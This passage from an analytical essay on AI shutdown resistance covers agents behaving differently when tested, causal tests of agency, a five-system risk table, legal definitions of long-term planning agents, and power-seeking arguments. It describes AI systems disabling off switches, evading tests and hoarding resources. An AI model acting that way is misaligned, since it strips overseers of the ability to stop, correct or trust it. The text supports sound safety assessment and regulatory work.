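Cohen describes an agent that reasons about the test, but simpler systems can also pass a test by behaving differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did. If developers repeatedly discard systems that resist in a recognizable test and copy the rest, they could breed the same kind of response. An assessor therefore can't assume that a system without a planner will behave in a test as it does elsewhere.

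Rare resistance is also hard to detect. If a system never resists in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of resistance could still be about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a system that received 10,000 shutdown requests a day would resist about ten times a day. The tests also cover only the kinds of interference that the assessor tried.

### Would the policy have been different?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a third alternative that an assessor could use. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

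Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 30 percent. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. Left now gives the 70 percent chance, and a mouse motivated by the cheese will switch to it. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if someone fits a wider pipe.

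To check why the mouse switched, the experimenter also runs trials in which its choice has no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse had been choosing a side to get the cheese, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice.

The answer can depend on whether the process that made the system counts as part of it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends, a policy generally doesn't adapt to a new environment, but training in that environment would have produced a different policy.

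The definition therefore suits amortized anticipation well. At the original checkpoint, walking is worth 5 and pulling the lever is worth 9. An assessor could disconnect the lever and train a new agent from scratch. Pulling the lever would then cost a point without preventing any stops, so it would be worth 4, and the new agent would learn to walk. Training therefore favours the lever because of its effect on the checkpoint. If the checkpoint instead works by override, a Q-learner that learns from executed actions values walking at 10 and the lever at 9, whether or not the lever works. It walks in both cases, so the lever's effect on the checkpoint doesn't influence its policy.

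Tagkopoulos and colleagues did much the same with bacteria when they reversed the usual order of warming and oxygen loss and let the population evolve again. An assessor can repeat this process for a small program or a fast-growing microbe, but retraining a leading language model for every possible threat would cost far too much. It would be cheaper to tell the finished system that its off switch no longer works and see whether its behavior changes. But a system whose behavior stays the same may still have learned in training to disable the switch.

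Kenton and colleagues also show why a design diagram can mislead. Earlier researchers had proposed a news recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of actual clicks, and argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was produced. If developers trained the model on records of how people clicked after seeing recommendations, a change in how people react would change the model and therefore the recommendations. In that case, the recommender would be influencing people in a goal-directed way. A recommender with the same diagram could lack this tendency if its user model came from a different procedure.

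The method's guarantee requires every agent to choose the best available action in every situation, including after each change, but real learners often don't. For example, a Q-learner that ignores overrides isn't choosing the best action at the checkpoint.

The results also depend on which variables the assessor includes. If the assessor leaves out what an agent values, the method labels the causes of the missing variable as what the agent values. Suppose an assessor records whether a robot stays switched on but not whether it finishes its deliveries. The robot might protect its power supply only because it needs power to make deliveries, but the assessor would conclude that the robot values staying on as an end in itself.

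The assessor must also decide which parts of a system to examine together. If the assessor treats the critic in an actor–critic method as the only agent, the system will appear not to be trying to influence its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues call this a modelling mistake, because the actor and critic together do influence the system's surroundings in pursuit of reward.

### Five systems compared

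The table applies all four methods to five systems. The Q-learner trained at the override checkpoint, with a log of executed actions. The policy-gradient agent trained in a grid with an off switch and a button that disables it. The evolved controller comes from a population in which operators sometimes switched robots off, and robots that did more work left more copies. The tree-search planner has a model that includes its operators, and it scores future states by how much work it completes. The last column shows whether the system's policy would be different if resisting a shutdown stopped working.

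| System | Architecture | Training history | Behaviour under varied threats | Would its policy be different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low risk: feedback only | Low risk: no training | Never resists | No |
| Q-learner trained with overrides | Low risk: looks up stored values | Low risk: overrides don't affect its values | Doesn't resist | No, even after retraining |
| Policy-gradient agent trained with an off switch | Low risk: no built-in search | High risk: interruptions lowered its reward | Resists the familiar switch, perhaps no others | Only after retraining |
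| Evolved controller | Low risk: fixed responses | High risk: interrupted robots left fewer copies | Resists what stopped its ancestors, perhaps nothing else | Only if it evolved again |
| Tree-search planner | High risk: run-time planning | Unclear: nobody trained it | Resists any threat in its model if resisting raises its score | Yes, once its model includes the change |

Langlois and Everitt's proofs support the entries for the Q-learner if it has trained long enough. They count genetic algorithms as reward maximization, which favours avoiding interruptions, so their analysis also supports the evolved controller's high grade. The entries for the policy-gradient agent and the planner are inferences from how those methods choose and reinforce actions.

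Grading by architecture gives a high grade only to the planner, although the policy-gradient agent and the evolved controller also resist. An assessor can identify those two from their training history, but can learn little that way about the planner, whose behaviour depends on its model and its scoring rule. The assessor should therefore begin with the system's objective and training history, then use its architecture to decide how widely to vary the tests. If repeating the training is practical, the assessor can do so to find out what a resistant habit is for.

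### Long-term planning agents in law

In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors proposed a legal category called *long-term planning agents*, based partly on planning. According to the definition an interviewer read to Cohen, such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice about the article from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reports that the proposal would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

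The words "plans" and "expects" describe what happens inside a system, but Cohen's central example, a reinforcement learner with a long horizon, is defined by how it is trained. A network trained by policy gradients on year-long tasks would be such a learner, yet it might act without planning or expecting anything. Its developer could argue that the definition doesn't apply, and a court would then need the kind of evidence that took researchers years to find in Sokoban networks. A law could avoid this problem by covering any system that developers optimize for results over a long period.

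Cohen's own reasoning fits that wording better. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however much internal computation they use, because they would act about as competently as a person. He also describes an agent that works in a sealed room and whose episode ends before anyone opens the door. He thinks people could safely build it, even if it understood how its actions affect the whole world, because it would be rewarded only for what happens inside the room. Its designers would still have to avoid choosing between such agents by their effects outside the room, since that selection could favor behavior that the agent's training does not reward.

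The proposed ban applies only above some level of capability, so it would not cover a small agent that has learned to press one button. That is reasonable for a rule about catastrophes. Cohen suggests using the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of capability. Osogami objects that this misses abilities that come from computation at run time. The European Union's AI Act has the same gap in the part he discusses. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is

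6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The figure would be the same whether users asked the model for immediate answers or ran it inside a search for days.

Osogami proposes to regulate agents by how many actions they can take without human involvement. In the simplest version, a regulator can allow sequences of T actions if people know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. This rule applies equally to agents that plan and agents that act from habit, and the regulator can count actions without knowing how the system works. But a harmful sequence can be as short as one action, as when the checkpoint agent pulls the lever that disables its checkpoint. Osogami assumes that developers can identify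 and remove harmful individual actions, which is easier when the action is pulling a lever than when the agent can run any computer command. Small risks can also add up as the limit rises. If each extension could hide an extra risk of 0.01 percent, a thousand extensions could hide about 10 percent.

Other organizations define agents partly or wholly by their independence from people. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, which would cover a capable system whether or not it plans. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, lists independent planning as one of four characteristics of increasingly agentic systems. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that definitions of "agent" vary with their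 purpose and that regulatory systems for the risks of AI agency are currently lacking. For rules about shutdown, independence is a more useful criterion than planning because it shows how much a system could do before anyone could stop it.

### From one off switch to power

People worry about AI systems that resist shutdown partly because they expect those systems to seek other kinds of power, such as money or computers. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that this argument often conflates: that power might help an agent reach its goals, that the agent might pursue power, and that it might pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. To show how these claims differ, Thorstad explains that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank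 even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues is the best-known formal support for the argument. It shows that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent does better by keeping more options open, and shutdown closes off nearly all of them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. An agent trying to take control would probably resist shutdown, but so could an agent that wasn't. He adds, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

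The gap is wider when the avoidance is a stored response. The checkpoint agent learned to pull the lever because pulling it raised its reward. None of its four action values is for gathering money or influence, so it can't have learned to gather either. A larger network could carry over more of what it learned, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

Thorstad also argues that the danger in Turner and colleagues' theorem may be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in forever but never leave. The theorem then implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour entering Dreamland. If a real agent would treat Dreamland as just another shutdown, then counting states does not reliably predict its behaviour.

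This objection doesn't work against learned avoidance. Suppose the checkpoint sends stopped agents to Dreamland, where every state has a reward of 0. Walking is still worth 5 and pulling the lever is still worth 9, so training still favours the lever. Thorstad's argument undermines one reason to expect agents in general to resist being stopped, but the danger from training that penalizes interruption remains.

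For the same reason, seeing a system disable a familiar off switch is weak evidence that it seeks power. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent chance that a system plans towards some long-term goal and a 90 percent chance that it has only trained habits. If a planner would disable a familiar switch 90 percent of the time and a system with only habits would do so 50 percent of the time, seeing it happen raises the chance of a planner to 17 percent. If the system instead defeats a new kind of shutdown, which a planner would still do 90 percent of the time but a system with only habits would do 5 percent of the time, the chance rises to 67 percent. Even then, the assessor wouldn't know whether gathering resources would help the planner reach its goal.

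Training can also directly produce a habit of gathering resources. The agents that had learned to open chests with scarce keys kept collecting keys even when they had more than they could use. Thorstad thinks that large language models are much less likely to make this kind of mistake, and that no known example comes close to the scale of a catastrophe. But the agents collected the extra keys without any threat of shutdown, so testing how they responded to an off switch would not have revealed the habit. An assessor would have to test separately whether a system collects more money, access or computing power than its task requires.
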